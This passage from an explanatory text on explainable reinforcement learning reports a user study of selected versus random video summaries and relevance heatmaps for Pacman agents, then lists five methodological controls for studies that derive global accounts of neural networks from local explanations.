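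Each of 133 participants watched short video summaries of the players. Some summaries showed five random scenes. The others showed five varied scenes in which the choice of move made a large difference to the player's expected reward. Half of the participants also saw relevance-propagation heatmaps over the videos. They had to name the objects that mattered most to each player, and choose the better player in three pairs:

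| Summary | Score for naming objects | Correct choices of player |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random scenes with heatmaps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected scenes | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected scenes with heatmaps | 2.55 | 71% |

Selecting the scenes improved the object scores both without heatmaps (effect size 0.34, measured as a rank correlation) and with them (0.58). It also significantly improved the choice of player when there were no heatmaps (0.30). Adding heatmaps had no significant benefit in either task. People who saw selected scenes with heatmaps scored somewhat higher for their descriptions of the players' strategies (2.13 against 1.50), but this difference could be due to chance. The tests could detect only improvements, so they can't show whether heatmaps did harm when the object score fell from 1.50 to 0.73.

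Some participants found the heatmaps hard to follow in a moving video. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore replaces them with a breakdown of the player's expected reward into its sources. The Pacman results suggest that a study of merged explanations should also show one group the same examples without explanations. Otherwise, researchers may credit the explanations with a benefit that came from well-chosen examples.

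### Controls for a careful study

A study that claims to build a global account from local explanations needs at least five controls:

1. Keep some inputs out of every step, including the choice of method and the number of rules, and use them only for the final prediction test. Some of them should come from another source, such as a different hospital, because inputs from the same source often share the same shortcuts.
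2. Repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. The resulting account should predict the trained network no better than the default does. If it still looks sensible, it probably describes the data or the researchers' expectations.
3. Repeat it with a second local method. LIME and Integrated Gradients gave CFIRE different rules with nearly equal fidelity, so a high score for one of them would not show which features the network used.
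4. Repeat it with a second sample of inputs, to check that the account doesn't depend on a few lucky examples. Huber and colleagues made ten different random summaries for this reason and divided them among the participants.
5. Plant a behaviour of known frequency, confirm that the network learned it, and don't tell the people who build the account. Give them some networks with nothing planted as well, to count false alarms. Score the planted cases separately, because missing a behaviour that affects 1% of inputs lowers the overall score by at most one point. Then vary the frequency to find out how rare a behaviour can be before the account misses it.
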